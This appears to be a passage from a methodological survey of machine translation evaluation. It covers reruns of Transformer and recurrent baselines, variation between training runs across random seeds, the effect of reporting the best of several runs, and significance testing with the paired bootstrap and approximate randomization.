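For pre-translation, the weak baseline already used BPE, because the method would otherwise have made the vocabulary too large. All four methods helped the weak baselines, but only bootstrapping helped both strong ones. Its gain on French was just 0.1 BLEU, which could easily be chance.

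Denkowski and Neubig attribute the losses to overlap between techniques. A dictionary mainly helps with rare words, which BPE and better training already handle. Pre-translation pushes every network towards the same older system, so the three networks in an ensemble make more similar mistakes and gain less from being combined. But dropout and bootstrapping helped Czech translation at least as much on the strong baseline as on the weak one.

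The first two improvements don't need extra networks, and they are enough to eliminate the gain from lexicon bias on French and turn it into a loss on Czech. Denkowski and Neubig argue that results on ensembles matter too, even if few groups have the resources to train three networks for every experiment or would ever deploy an ensemble. Their reason is that engineers can train one compact network to imitate an ensemble, so a method that fails on ensembles is of limited use in practice.

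### Recurrent networks and Transformers under one set-up

Chen and colleagues asked how much of the Transformer's lead came from self-attention and how much from the training techniques introduced with it. They implemented a convolutional network, two Transformers and an improved recurrent network, RNMT+, in the same software framework, with the same preprocessed data and scoring. They did not average checkpoints, and they reported each network's mean score over 21 consecutive evaluations instead of its best score.

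RNMT+ borrows several techniques from the Transformer, including label smoothing, layer normalization (which keeps internal values in a stable range) and multi-head attention (which looks at the source sentence in several ways at once). It also has a deeper two-directional encoder than Google's earlier recurrent network. These are the results from English to German:

| Network | BLEU | GPUs | Hours | Weights (millions) | Operations per sentence pair (billions) |
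|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 25.01 | 32 | 20 | 263 | 15.7 |
| Small Transformer | 27.26 | 16 | 17 | 93 | 6.2 |
| Large Transformer | 27.94 | 16 | 48 | 375 | 31.2 |
| RNMT+ | 28.49 | 32 | 40 | 379 | 28.1 |

The Transformer kept almost all of its lead over the convolutional network but lost its lead over recurrent networks. Google's earlier recurrent network had scored 24.67 BLEU. The improvements added 3.8 points, which put the improved network half a point ahead of the large Transformer. From English to French, it led by 0.27.

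The team also removed techniques one at a time from the French systems. Without label smoothing, RNMT+ lost 0.67 points and the Transformer lost 0.24. Without multi-head attention, they lost 0.56 and 0.90 respectively. Without layer normalization, neither could complete training. The Transformer's lead therefore includes the effect of techniques that also work in other networks, so it can't all be credited to self-attention.

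The team that reran the Transformer for comparison with RNMT+ included two of the Transformer's designers, Llion Jones and Niki Parmar, and several people who had built Google's recurrent system. This lessens the usual worry that a team neglects its rivals' systems. Their large Transformer still scored below the published 28.4. They attribute this to averaging evaluations, not averaging checkpoints, and differences in text processing and scoring, and found that the extra text processing alone added about 0.6 points. RNMT+ and the Transformer also used different batch sizes and loss functions, so the half-point lead is weaker evidence than the 3.8-point improvement.

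### Modified Transformers

In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) rebuilt a much larger set of published ideas. They compared 51 variants with an ordinary Transformer of 223 million weights, keeping the data, batch size, number of steps and nearly all training settings the same. For most variants they also matched either the number of weights or the amount of computation. They tested each variant on English-to-German translation and on several tasks that involve pretraining on general text.

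The ordinary Transformer scored 26.62 BLEU in translation. Of the 51 variants, 20 scored higher, but only five by at least 0.4 points, which was DynamicConv's lead in the table reporting its record. The largest gain, 0.52, came from a simpler form of normalization. Of the other four gains, three came from changing the function inside each layer and one from using more, narrower layers. Across all tasks, most variants brought no meaningful benefit. Those that helped were mostly small changes, networks with more weights or slower computation, or ideas originally developed in the same codebase.

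DynamicConv scored 17.03, more than nine points below the ordinary Transformer, although it had tied with self-attention in Wu, Fan and colleagues' own controlled comparison. A gap this large looks more like the result of unsuitable settings or a fault in the new implementation than a fair measure of the design.

Narang and colleagues considered both explanations. They asked the developers of 12 techniques to check the new code, and the six who replied all confirmed it was correct. Errors could remain in the code for the other techniques.

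To test whether unsuitable settings were to blame, they tuned the Universal Transformer, which applies the same layer repeatedly. Only two of the 25 configurations they tried improved on the starting point. The best reduced its pretraining loss from 2.40 to 2.265, still worse than the ordinary Transformer's 2.182. They also argue that if settings mattered so much, some of the other variants should have happened to work well with the shared ones. This argument is not entirely convincing, because the shared settings came from years of work on ordinary Transformers and probably suit them best. The experiment is better evidence that many gains depend on particular code and settings than that the ideas are worthless.

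Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) found a similar result for newer modifications to language models in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*. They trained a baseline with 1.2 billion weights and 19 modified versions on the same text in the same order, with computation per step differing by at most 0.13 percent. On 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning, six modified versions scored clearly above the baseline, six clearly below, and seven about the same. Only two of the six gains remained significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

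One of these two, which changes where normalization happens, failed to train at 3 billion weights with any of the three random seeds. The other, Softpick, lets the network ignore less relevant words completely. It raised average accuracy by 0.9 percentage points and also trained stably at the larger size. Zhao and colleagues did not tune any modification separately, so the shared training recipe may partly explain the failures. They also chose the modifications by hand, so the success rate doesn't apply to all published ideas.

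### Translating all words at once

Research on non-autoregressive translation shows the effect of weak baselines on a whole line of work. An ordinary network produces a sentence piece by piece, and each piece depends on those before it. A non-autoregressive network predicts all the pieces at once, which is faster but makes them harder to coordinate. For example, "Thank you" can be "Danke schön" or "Vielen Dank" in German, and Helcl and colleagues note that such a network may mix the two and produce "Danke Dank".

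Schmidt and colleagues tested four published approaches with the same training data, vocabulary and scoring, and similar training settings. The basic network scored 21.2 on WMT14 English to German. Connectionist temporal classification (CTC), which lets the network leave some output positions blank, raised this to 25.5. Glancing training, which shows the network some of the correct words while it learns, added 2.9 points to the basic network but only 0.2 to the CTC one. Deep supervision, which also trains the intermediate layers to translate, usually made no significant difference.

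Some details that researchers had copied from paper to paper did more harm than good. For example, many networks feed a copy of the source sentence into the decoder. Schmidt and colleagues tried three ways of doing this with three networks. The test score rose in two of the nine combinations, by 0.7 and 0.2 points. In the others it stayed the same or fell, by as much as 8.8 points.

Speed claims also depended on the baseline. Kasai, Pappas and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Encoder, Shallow Decoder*, argued that earlier papers had compared new networks with needlessly slow ordinary ones. Most of the time goes into writing the translation, so moving layers from the decoder, which writes it, to the encoder, which reads the source, makes an ordinary network much faster. Schmidt and colleagues made this change along with other standard improvements, and the time per sentence on a GPU fell from 166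 to 79 milliseconds while BLEU rose from 26.2 to 26.7. Their non-autoregressive CTC network with glancing training took 13 milliseconds and scored 25.7. It was 13 times as fast as the usual baseline but only about 6 times as fast as the improved one.

Helcl had helped develop the CTC approach, so he had little reason to test it carelessly. He and his colleagues trained CTC models of five sizes on data from the 2021 WMT evaluation and measured their speed under the rules of that year's efficient translation contest. The largest model scored 28.4 on WMT14 English to German, slightly above the best published non-autoregressive result in their table, 28.2. On the 2021 test set, where scores are higher because each sentence has several references, it scored 47.8, while a smaller ordinary Transformer trained on the same kind of machine-translated data scored 51.6.

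In the contest, the non-autoregressive models were faster only when a GPU translated one sentence at a time. With larger batches or on a CPU, the autoregressive systems were faster. Schmidt and colleagues, however, had found the non-autoregressive models about 2.5 times as fast on a CPU. The results probably differ because the contest systems were far more heavily optimized than the baseline in Schmidt and colleagues' Python code.

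### What counts as a fair budget

Reruns have to give every system the same training budget, which can be measured in several ways. Equal numbers of training steps are easy to arrange but often misleading. A step in Ott and colleagues' large-batch recipe covers 16 times as much text as one in the original recipe, so a comparison at equal steps would favour the larger batch.

Whether two models were trained with equal computation depends on the unit used to measure it. In Chen and colleagues' comparison, RNMT+ needed 10 percent fewer arithmetic operations per sentence pair than the large Transformer and finished training 8 hours sooner. But it ran on twice as many GPUs and used 1,280 GPU-hours against 768, because a recurrent network has to process words one after another, which leaves much of the hardware idle.

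Comparing models with equal numbers of weights can be just as misleading. The Switch Transformer in Narang and colleagues' study has about five times as many weights as the ordinary network, but it uses only a few of them for each word and needs almost the same number of operations. The comparison behind its 0.19 BLEU gain is therefore fair on computation but not on memory. The Universal Transformer has fewer weights than the ordinary network (84 million compared with 223 million) but needs almost four times the computation.

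Tuning effort is the hardest to equalize, because much of it happened before the experiment began. If both systems get 32 tuning trials but one starts from settings that researchers have refined for years, the other is at a disadvantage. Counting the trials is still better than ignoring them, and authors can do it easily. Keeping all settings fixed tests only whether a method helps when added to an existing system without further tuning.

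In Popel and Bojar's comparison of a small and a large Transformer, the winner depends on training time. The small one needs less memory, so on the same GPU it can use batches of 4,500 tokens, against 2,000 for the large one. The small Transformer leads after a few hours, but the large one overtakes it in less than a day and is up to 1.8 BLEU ahead after three days.

The large network overtakes the small one earlier when they are compared at equal amounts of text rather than equal training time. The small network processes 36.7 million tokens an hour and the large one 15.0 million, so when their scores meet at equal training time, the small network has processed more than twice as much text. Shortly before that point, the small network scores higher at equal training time, but the large one already scores higher at equal amounts of text. They can't be compared at equal numbers of weights,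 since size is the main difference between them. Readers can use a learning curve to compare the networks at the budget that matters to them, which they can't do with a single pair of BLEU scores.

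## How much scores vary between training runs

Two training runs of the same system usually end with different BLEU scores, even with the same data, settings and scoring. The difference is a few hundredths of a point in some set-ups and more than two points in others. A team that trains each system only once can't tell how much of a gap between two systems comes from its method and how much from this variation.

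### Where the variation comes from

Most training programs take a random seed, a number that starts a pseudorandom number generator. The generator determines the network's starting weights, the way training sentences are shuffled into batches, and the random choices in dropout. Changing the seed changes all three, so training ends with different weights. Two networks trained with different seeds may be equally good and still word many sentences differently, and one of them will happen to match the reference translations more often.

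Fixing the seed removes only part of this variation. A GPU adds many numbers in parallel, and the order of the additions can change between runs, which matters because the hardware rounds each result. With three significant digits, for example, adding 0.4 to 100 twice gives 100, because each sum rounds back to 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. Training repeats such sums over thousands of steps, so tiny differences can grow. *Towards Inferential Reproducibility of Machine Learning Research* (Hagmann, Meier and Riezler, 2023) cites evidence that scores can vary even when the data, settings and hardware are identical, and that researchers can't eliminate all of this variation. Reducing it can also slow training. On large clusters, hardware failures and interruptions also add randomness, according to *Scaling Laws for Neural Machine Translation* (Ghorbani,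 Firat and colleagues, 2021).

Lankford (2024), in *Enhancing Neural Machine Translation of Low-Resource Languages*, shows how much scores can differ between two runs with the same seed. He trained models to translate between English and Irish using two versions of one program, a notebook on a Google cloud GPU and a script on a different, local GPU. The notebook version scored 37.6 BLEU into Irish and 57.6 into English, while the script version scored 36.4 and 56.6. Lankford attributes the gaps to chance and the different hardware, although differences between the two programs could also have contributed. The training set had only about 24,000 sentence pairs, so gaps this large may be less likely on WMT14. Elsewhere in the thesis, Lankford presents the 37.6 as a gain of 1.6 points over an earlier system's 36.0, but the gain would have been only 0.4 with the script version.

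A repeated run can also become unstable. In *Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali*, Pant, Newpane and colleagues (2026) trained three small language models to answer instructions in Nepali written in Latin letters. They repeated the run for one combination of model and seed, partly to keep their software versions consistent. In the second run, the validation loss jumped from 1.46 to 6.99 within 100 steps before recovering. Generating answers was much more stable than training. When the team reran one finished model with later software, all 1,000 answers were identical to the originals.

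### Hundreds of runs before neural translation

Researchers knew about this problem before neural networks became standard. Older systems scored each candidate translation by a weighted sum of features, such as how often a phrase pair occurred in the training data. An optimizer searched for the weights that gave the highest BLEU on a tuning set. The search involved random choices, so repeating it gave different weights and a different test score, but most teams ran it only once per system.

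*Better Hypothesis Testing for Statistical Machine Translation* (Clark, Dyer and colleagues, 2011) compared two kinds of phrase-based system on Chinese-to-English travel expressions, with 300 optimizer runs for each. It also tested whether splitting German words into parts improved translation into English, with 50 runs for each system.

| Comparison | Mean BLEU of baseline | Mean BLEU of new system | Standard deviations on the test set |
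|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese to English | 48.4 | 49.9 | 0.5 and 0.4 |
| German to English | 18.5 | 18.7 | 0.1 and 0.2 |

With so many runs, Clark and colleagues could be confident that both improvements were real. A team that ran each German system only once would have had much weaker evidence. If scores are normally distributed with these standard deviations, one run of the better German system would score below one run of the baseline nearly one time in five. For Chinese, where the gap is 1.5 points, this would happen about one time in a hundred.

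The Chinese systems' scores also varied more on the test set than on the tuning set, where the standard deviations were only 0.2 and 0.1. The optimizer found solutions that scored almost equally well on the tuning sentences, but some worked better than others on new text. A team that checks only its validation scores can therefore underestimate how much its test scores vary.

Clark and colleagues then applied a significance test to different selections of runs. The test produces a p-value, which is the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the two systems were equally good. Researchers usually call a gap significant if the p-value is below 0.05.

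| Runs of each system | p-value, Chinese to English | p-value, German to English |
|---|---|---|
| 1, with a high-scoring baseline run and a low-scoring new run | 0.25 | 0.95 |
| 1, with the median run of both | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| 1, with a low-scoring baseline run and a high-scoring new run | 0.0003 | 0.003 |
| 5, chosen at random | 0.001 to 0.034 | 0.001 to 0.38 |
| 50, chosen at random | 0.001 | 0.001 to 0.33 |

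The ranges in the last two rows cover 95 percent of 250 simulated comparisons. A team with one run of each German system could have found a highly significant improvement or no sign of one, depending on luck. Five runs were enough to establish the 1.5-point gap reliably, but even 50 runs sometimes left the 0.2-point gap uncertain. This may be partly because extra runs can't remove the uncertainty that comes from the choice of test sentences.

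Clark and colleagues recommended running each system at least three times, and more for subtle effects. For examining translations by hand, they recommended using the run with the median score. They also suspected that researchers trusted only gains above one BLEU point partly because they knew smaller gains often failed to reappear.

### Four runs of each neural network

Neural networks have millions of weights instead of a handful, so these figures don't carry over directly. Britz and colleagues trained each recurrent network in their large study four times with different starting weights. Their standard deviations on newstest2013 mostly lay between 0.05 and 0.3 BLEU. These are some of their results:

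| Network | Mean BLEU | Standard deviation | Best of four runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, with a two-layer encoder | 21.78 | 0.05 | 21.83 |
| Four-layer encoder | 21.85 | 0.32 | 22.23 |
| Different recurrent cell (LSTM instead of GRU) | 22.22 | 0.08 | 22.33 |
| Four-layer encoder that reads the source in one direction only, reversed | 21.32 | 0.42 | 21.89 |
| Eight-layer encoder with shortcut connections between layers | 19.23 | 1.96 | 21.97 |

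The four-layer encoder beats the baseline by only 0.07 BLEU points on average, but its best run beats the baseline's best run by 0.40, the same as DynamicConv's lead on WMT14. The one-directional encoder has a lower mean than the baseline but a higher best score. Only one of the eight-layer encoder's four runs trained successfully, and that run beat every baseline run. A team that got this run first could have reported a small gain for a design that failed to train in the other three.

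The gain from changing the recurrent cell is more convincing. The change raised the mean by 0.44. Even if both true standard deviations were as high as 0.2, the difference between two four-run averages would have a standard error of only 0.14, about a third of the gain.

The standard deviations are rough estimates. The baseline's is 0.05 in most of the study's tables but 0.25 in the table on beam search, where the length penalty is almost the same. Such a small change in decoding can hardly have made the network five times as variable, so the two figures probably come from different sets of runs. Pant and colleagues point out that a 95 percent interval for the true standard deviation runs from 0.52 to 6.3 times the value measured in three runs. For four runs, the interval is 0.57 to 3.7 times the measured value, so both of the baseline's figures would be compatible with a true value between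 about 0.14 and 0.19.

Gehring and colleagues' newstest2014 scores give another estimate. The best of their three runs scored 0.23 BLEU above the average of the three. The best of three normally distributed scores is, on average, about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, which suggests a standard deviation of about 0.27 BLEU. With only three runs this is a loose guess, but it is in the same range as Britz and colleagues' figures.

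### Seeds and Transformers

Ding and colleagues repeated their Arabic experiments on vocabulary size with other seeds, training the six-layer Transformer four times with each setting. They published a plot of the scores without standard deviations. Even the best runs with 16,000 or 32,000 merges scored well below the leading settings, so seed variation does not explain the loss of two or three points from a large vocabulary. The three best settings often had similar scores. In the original Arabic-to-English experiment, they scored 30.8, 30.6 and 30.5, and with differences that small, their order could easily change in another set of runs.

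Ghorbani and colleagues measured how much Transformers vary between runs when trained on much more data. They trained English-to-German networks of eight sizes on about 2.2 billion sentence pairs, using four seeds for each size. They took the median loss over the last 50,000 steps of each run, which smooths out short-term fluctuations. On the 2019 WMT news test set, the standard deviation of the final loss averaged less than 0.003, equivalent to a change in perplexity of about 0.3 percent.

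A stable loss doesn't guarantee a stable BLEU score. The loss depends on the probability a network gives each reference word after seeing the correct words before it. BLEU is computed from the translation the network writes, where one different word early on can change the rest of the sentence. Pant and colleagues measured both kinds of score for the same models and found that likelihood scores varied between seeds by 0.1 to 0.4 percent of their mean, while chrF++, which compares character and word sequences with a reference, varied by 2 to 3 percent. The contrast is probably smaller for translation, because their models were answering instructions, which leaves more freedom in what to write.

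### What a standard deviation of 0.2 implies

A standard deviation of 0.2 BLEU is a reasonable working value for a recurrent network on WMT14, and a plausible one for a Transformer. If two systems are equally good and each has this standard deviation, the difference between one run of each has a standard deviation of

√(0.2² + 0.2²) = 0.28.

A difference of 0.3 is then only 1.06 standard deviations from zero. If the scores follow a normal distribution, two equally good systems will differ by at least 0.3 about 29 percent of the time, and the new system will score higher in half of those cases. They will differ by at least 0.4, DynamicConv's lead in the table that reports its record, about 16 percent of the time. A gap of at least 0.1, the margin by which Ott and colleagues beat the previous record, will occur about 72 percent of the time.

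Averaging several runs reduces the noise. To detect a true gap with 80 percent power at the usual significance level of 0.05, a team needs about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation / gap)²

runs of each system. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. For a standard deviation of 0.2 and a gap of 0.3, the result is 7 runs of each system, or 14 in total. The formula treats the standard deviation as known, and a team that has to estimate it from the same runs needs one or two more. Halving the gap quadruples the number of runs, and a true gap of 0.1 would take 63 runs of each system. With the three runs that Clark and colleagues recommend as a minimum, a team can reliably detect only gaps of about 0.46 or more.

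These results depend heavily on the standard deviation:

| Standard deviation | Chance that two equal systems differ by 0.3 or more, with one run each | Runs of each system needed to detect a true gap of 0.3 | Average gain from reporting the best of five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3% | 2 | 0.12 |
| 0.2 | 29% | 7 | 0.23 |
| 0.3 | 48% | 16 | 0.35 |
| 0.5 | 67% | 44 | 0.58 |

A single run of each system is fairly good evidence for a gap of 0.3 BLEU if the standard deviation between training runs is 0.1, but almost worthless if it is 0.5. Readers who don't know the standard deviation therefore can't judge the gap. Teams that can't run every system many times can at least repeat the baseline a few times and publish the spread.

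The calculation also assumes that the team made only one comparison, which it had planned in advance. A team might instead try five variants of a method, none of which has any effect, and compare the best one with a single run of the baseline. With a standard deviation of 0.2 BLEU, the best variant would lead by at least 0.3 BLEU about 39 percent of the time.

### The best of several tries

Some teams train a system several times and report only the highest score. If scores have a standard deviation of 0.2 BLEU between runs, this adds an average of 0.11 BLEU for two runs, 0.23 for five and 0.31 for ten. A team that compares its best of five runs with a rival's single run therefore gains, on average, more than half of DynamicConv's lead.

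The advantage is smaller if the team picks the run by its validation score and then reports that run's test score. The average gain is then 0.23 multiplied by the correlation between validation and test scores across runs. The team gains nothing if the scores are uncorrelated and the full 0.23 if they are perfectly correlated, in which case the chosen network does translate the test set better than a typical one.

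Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, recommended reporting the expected best score for a given number of tries. A team that has made N tries sorts their scores from lowest to highest, v1 to vN, and calculates

expected best of n = Σ vi × [ (i/N)^n − ((i − 1)/N)^n ],

where the sum runs over all N scores. The term (i/N)^n is the probability that n scores drawn at random from the list are all vi or lower. Subtracting the same probability for the next lower score leaves the probability that vi is the highest score drawn.

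Suppose five runs score 26.6, 26.8, 26.9, 27.0 and 27.2. For n = 1, each has a weight of 0.2, and the formula gives the ordinary mean, 26.90. For n = 3, the weights are 0.008, 0.056, 0.152, 0.296 and 0.488, and the expected best is 27.07. For n = 5, it is 27.13. That is below the highest score, 27.2, because the same run can be drawn more than once, so five draws may miss the best run.

The same formula works when the tries differ in learning rate or dropout rate as well as seed. Plotting each method's expected best validation score against the number of tries then shows how the methods compare at equal tuning effort. One method may lead after three tries and another after thirty, which a table with one score per method would not show. The curves also depend on the range from which a team draws its settings, so two teams can get different curves for the same network.

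Luck also accounts for part of the benefit of tuning. If the standard deviation between seeds is 0.2 BLEU, training 32 models with identical settings and keeping the best can raise the score by up to 0.41 BLEU. That is a sizeable part of the 1.07 BLEU that Jaderberg and colleagues gained by trying 32 different settings.

### Fine-tuned models and small data sets in 2026

Run-to-run variation can be much larger when training data are scarce. In *MGhana-ST*, Acquaye, Johnson and colleagues (2026) tested whether one model trained on four Ghanaian language varieties, Ga, Twi, Ewe and Fante, translates speech into English text better than a separate model for each. They combined part of Whisper, a pretrained speech recognition model, with a new decoder, and had 12.8 hours of training audio in total.

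In an earlier version of the study, the team trained each model once and found that joint training raised scores for three of the four languages by 1.68 to 2.95 BLEU. When they repeated the experiment with three seeds, the gains disappeared.

| Language | Average change from joint training | Standard deviation, separate model | Standard deviation, joint model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ga | +0.51 | 1.63 | 0.35 |
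| Twi | +0.06 | 2.20 | 0.07 |

If joint training made no difference, comparing single runs with these standard deviations would still show a gain of 1.68 points or more about 16 percent of the time for Ga and 22 percent for Twi. The losses for the other two languages were much larger, at 6.99 points for Ewe and 5.11 for Fante.

The separate models, which served as the baseline, varied far more than the joint ones. Rerunning only the new system, as researchers might to save computing time, would therefore have made the results look stable. Acquaye and colleagues kept the division into training and test recordings fixed, so their figures cover only the variation from training. Standard deviations from three runs are also very imprecise, so the true difference between the two kinds of model could be much smaller than the one in the table.

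Pant and colleagues found less variation with 9,000 training examples, but still enough to affect a ranking. Over three seeds, two of their models averaged 30.61 and 30.51 on chrF++, with standard deviations of 0.97 and 0.76. Individual runs ranged from 29.53 to 31.42 for the first model and from 29.97 to 31.38 for the second, so either could have scored more than a point higher in a comparison of single runs. They concluded that a difference of about one chrF++ point between single runs is meaningless.

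Teams also have to decide whether to count failed runs. After their repeated run diverged, Pant and colleagues excluded any run whose validation loss rose above 1.5 times its best earlier value after step 500. They acknowledged that they set this rule after seeing the failed run's test scores. Britz and colleagues kept their failed runs, which is why the eight-layer encoder has such a low mean. Readers need both the scores and the number of failures, because excluding failures gives a better estimate of the quality a user gets after retrying, while including them shows how often a retry is necessary.

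### Should researchers vary only the seed?

The usual advice is to train each system with several seeds and compare the averages. In *We need to talk about random seeds*, Bethard (2022) argues that researchers should instead tune the seed like the learning rate, trying several values and keeping the one with the best validation score. He also accepts using seeds to build an ensemble or to measure how sensitive a network is to its seed.

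Bethard considers two common practices risky. The first is fixing a single seed to make results reproducible. A fixed seed does not guarantee identical results, and it may make the network look worse than it could be. The second is comparing two systems by training each several times, varying only the seed. Bethard says most of those runs are needlessly poor examples if the aim is to compare the best network that each design can produce. If the aim is to compare the designs in general, the runs cover only a small and biased part of what each design can do, because all the other settings stay fixed.

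One survey covered 85 papers from 2015 to 2021 that contained the phrases "random seed" and "neural network". Of these, 24 used a single fixed seed and another 24 varied only the seed to compare systems, so more than half used seeds in a way the survey classifies as risky. The true share may be higher, because the search missed papers that never mention a seed, and many of those probably used one fixed value.

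Bethard's second objection is too strong for comparisons that test a change to an existing system. If a team adds a method to a baseline, keeps every other setting and trains both versions with seven seeds, the averages show whether the method helps with those settings. The objection does apply if the team claims that the method is better in general, because the shared settings may suit one version more than the other.

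A tuned learning rate often works well on similar data, but there is no reason to expect a tuned seed to keep its advantage after a change of vocabulary or hardware. The highest score among several seeds therefore measures one trained network and is weak evidence about the method. Even a comparison between trained networks is fair only if both teams try the same number of seeds.

### Measuring several sources of variation at once

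Hagmann and colleagues would rather measure the variation than try to remove it. If researchers fix the seed, the settings and the software so that others can reproduce a score exactly, the result applies only to that one configuration on that one test set. Hagmann and colleagues instead train a system under many configurations and split the variance of its scores into parts. In a simple case with test sentences and one setting, such as the dropout rate, the total is

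total variance = variance between sentences + variance between settings + the rest.

The reliability of the evaluation is the share of the variation in scores that comes from the sentences. If it is high, scores differ mostly because some sentences are harder than others, and the choice of setting matters little.

Aghajanyan and colleagues (2021) reported a record in text summarization with a new way of fine-tuning BART, a pretrained language model. The usual score in summarization is ROUGE, which, like BLEU, counts overlaps with a human reference. On a collection of news articles, their method scored 44.38 on one version of ROUGE, against 44.16 for ordinary fine-tuning. They trained with ten random seeds and reported the highest score.

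Hagmann and colleagues first compared the best run of each method and confirmed the improvement, with 44.72 for the new method and 44.15 for ordinary fine-tuning. They then averaged the scores over every combination of settings in the range the original paper gave, with five seeds for each. The new method's average fell to 41.06, about three points below ordinary fine-tuning. Most of the loss came from one setting, which controls how strongly the method discourages large changes to the model.

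It is reasonable to ignore the bad values of that setting when judging the record, since users would avoid them by tuning on validation data. Ignoring them is harder to justify when judging the method, because its purpose was to make fine-tuning less sensitive to such choices. Hagmann and colleagues admit that there is no agreed way to choose the range of settings, and they don't offer their analysis as a new basis for ranking systems.

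The seed accounted for only 0.7 percent of the variance in scores for individual summaries, compared with 15.0 percent for the critical setting and 55.8 percent for differences between articles, so they describe its effect as negligible. But scores differ enormously between summaries, and the seed's share corresponds to a standard deviation of about 1.1 ROUGE points in the system's average score, several times the gap of 0.22 in the original paper. Ordinary fine-tuning varied by less than 0.2 points over 18 seeds. The estimate for the new method comes from only five seeds, but it suggests that even a small percentage of the variance can be enough to decide which system sets a record.

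A second data set, of Reddit posts, shows how a result can depend on missing details. The original paper reported a gain from 24.19 to 30.31 but did not specify the split between training and test sets. Using a split from another paper, Hagmann and colleagues found a significant gain on only one of three versions of ROUGE, and it was small.

Belz and colleagues (2021) summarize such repetitions with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the repeated scores as a percentage of their mean. For a system that averages 28 BLEU with a standard deviation of 0.2, the coefficient is 0.7 percent. This makes it easy to compare results on different scales, but it doesn't separate the effect of the seed from that of the settings or the data. Hagmann and colleagues' method separates these effects, and a team can apply it to runs already made while tuning. However, it needs a score for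 every test sentence, so a translation team would have to replace ordinary BLEU with a sentence-level version or another metric.

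## Test-set size and significance tests

Training each system many times doesn't remove the luck in the choice of test sentences. The 3,000 sentences of newstest2014 are a sample of all the news a system might have to translate, and every system happens to match the reference better on some sentences than on others. A different 3,000 sentences would have given a different gap and might have changed which system scored higher.

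Koehn (2004), in *Statistical Significance Tests for Machine Translation Evaluation*, measured how much BLEU scores vary between small test sets, using 30,000 sentences from the proceedings of the European Parliament. He trained the same phrase-based program to translate into English from each of ten languages. The test sentences existed in all the languages, so he could score every system against the same English references. On 100 blocks of 300 consecutive sentences, the Spanish system's BLEU score ranged from 21 to 37. When he spread each sample of 300 over the whole collection, the range shrank to 27 to 31, because neighbouring sentences tend to share a topic and style. The Spanish system led the Danish one by 2.0 points on all 30,000 sentences, but in the samples of 300 it did anything from winning by about 4 points to losing by 0.07.

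The sentences in newstest2014 are clustered because they come from news articles. The usual significance tests treat sentences as independent, so they may understate the uncertainty.

### The paired bootstrap

Researchers rarely have 30,000 spare sentences. Koehn's method, the paired bootstrap, makes new test sets out of the old one:

1. Draw 3,000 sentences at random from the 3,000 test sentences, putting each one back after drawing it. Some sentences then appear several times, and about 37 percent don't appear at all.
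2. Compute BLEU for both systems on the drawn sentences.
3. Note which system scores higher.
4. Repeat this 1,000 times.

If one system wins at least 95 percent of the draws, Koehn concludes that it is better at the 95 percent level. In his experiments, 98 percent of the conclusions at levels from 95 to 97.9 percent agreed with the result on all 30,000 sentences.

Notes from a reading group at ÚFAL (2013), a computational linguistics institute in Prague, explain why the share of draws won is not quite a p-value. The null hypothesis is that the new system is no better than the old one on the whole population of sentences. But the draws come from a test set on which the new system won, so their gaps centre on the observed gap instead of on zero. The program corrects for this by computing the p-value as the share of draws in which the gap is more than twice the observed one.

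On a large test set, the gaps in the draws are roughly symmetric around the observed gap, so about as many draws fall below zero as exceed twice the observed gap. Koehn's simpler count therefore gives nearly the same result. If the observed gap is 0.3 BLEU and the gaps in the draws have a standard deviation of 0.31, the new system wins about 83 percent of the draws, and the p-value is about 0.17.

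### Approximate randomization

Riezler and Maxwell (2005), in *On Some Pitfalls in Automatic Evaluation and Significance Testing for MT*, noted that researchers were reporting gains as small as 0.3 BLEU at confidence levels as low as 70 percent. They recommended a stricter test, approximate randomization. Its null hypothesis is that the two systems do not differ, so that either could just as well have produced any of the translations. The test works as follows:

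1. Compute the gap between the two systems, ignoring its sign.
2. Go through the test sentences and, with probability one half for each, swap the two systems' translations.
3. Compute the gap between the two shuffled sets.
4. Repeat the shuffle R times, and count the number of times, c, that the shuffled gap is at least as large as the real one.
5. Calculate p = (c + 1)/(R + 1).

If 3,356 of 10,000 shuffles give a gap of at least 0.3, the p-value is 0.336. This is twice the bootstrap figure above because it includes gaps in either direction. Two interchangeable systems would differ by at least this much about a third of the time, which is not the same as a 34 percent chance that the systems are equally good.

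The bootstrap assumes that the test sentences represent the population, which allows conclusions about other sentences of the same kind. Approximate randomization does not assume this, but strictly its conclusion applies only to the test sentences. Riezler and Maxwell compared the two methods on five pairs of nearly identical systems, using NIST, a relative of BLEU that gives more weight to rare words. The bootstrap gave p-values from 0.013 to 0.039, and approximate randomization gave 0.025 to 0.079. They concluded that the bootstrap finds significance too easily. But approximate randomization also gave p-values of 0.05 or less for four of the five pairs. All five pairs included the same system, so one unusual output could have affected every result. The blog post *Statistical significance testing* (2020) reports that the two tests usually led to the same conclusions in later work on machine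 translation.

SacreBLEU has offered paired bootstrap resampling and paired approximate randomization since version 2.0. Both tests need each system's translations, so no tool can use them to compare DynamicConv's 29.7 BLEU with a 29.3 copied from another paper.

An author who has only the new system's translations can still bootstrap a confidence interval for its score. This is a poor substitute for a paired test, because the interval includes variation that affects both systems alike, such as hard sentences that lower both scores. For one of Koehn's samples of 300 sentences, the interval ran from 26.5 to 30.7 BLEU. With ten times as many sentences, it would still be about 1.3 points wide.

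### A 6.8-point gap from one sentence

Many authors judge significance by the size of the BLEU gap. To show how this can fail, Marie and colleagues replaced one sentence in Tohoku-AIP-NTT's Japanese-to-English output with a single token repeated 10,000 times. The extra tokens matched almost nothing in the references, so they lowered the share of matching n-grams across the whole test set, and BLEU fell from 25.5 to 18.7. The same change to Volctrans's Chinese-to-English output lowered BLEU from 36.6 to 32.2. Neither drop was significant under the paired bootstrap.

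An exercise from ÚFAL considers two systems whose outputs differ in one sentence out of 1,000. In approximate randomization, every shuffle either swaps that sentence or leaves it in place. The gap is the same size either way, so the p-value is 1. In the bootstrap, about 37 percent of the draws omit the sentence and end in a tie. The better system wins the other 63 percent, well below the 95 percent needed for significance.

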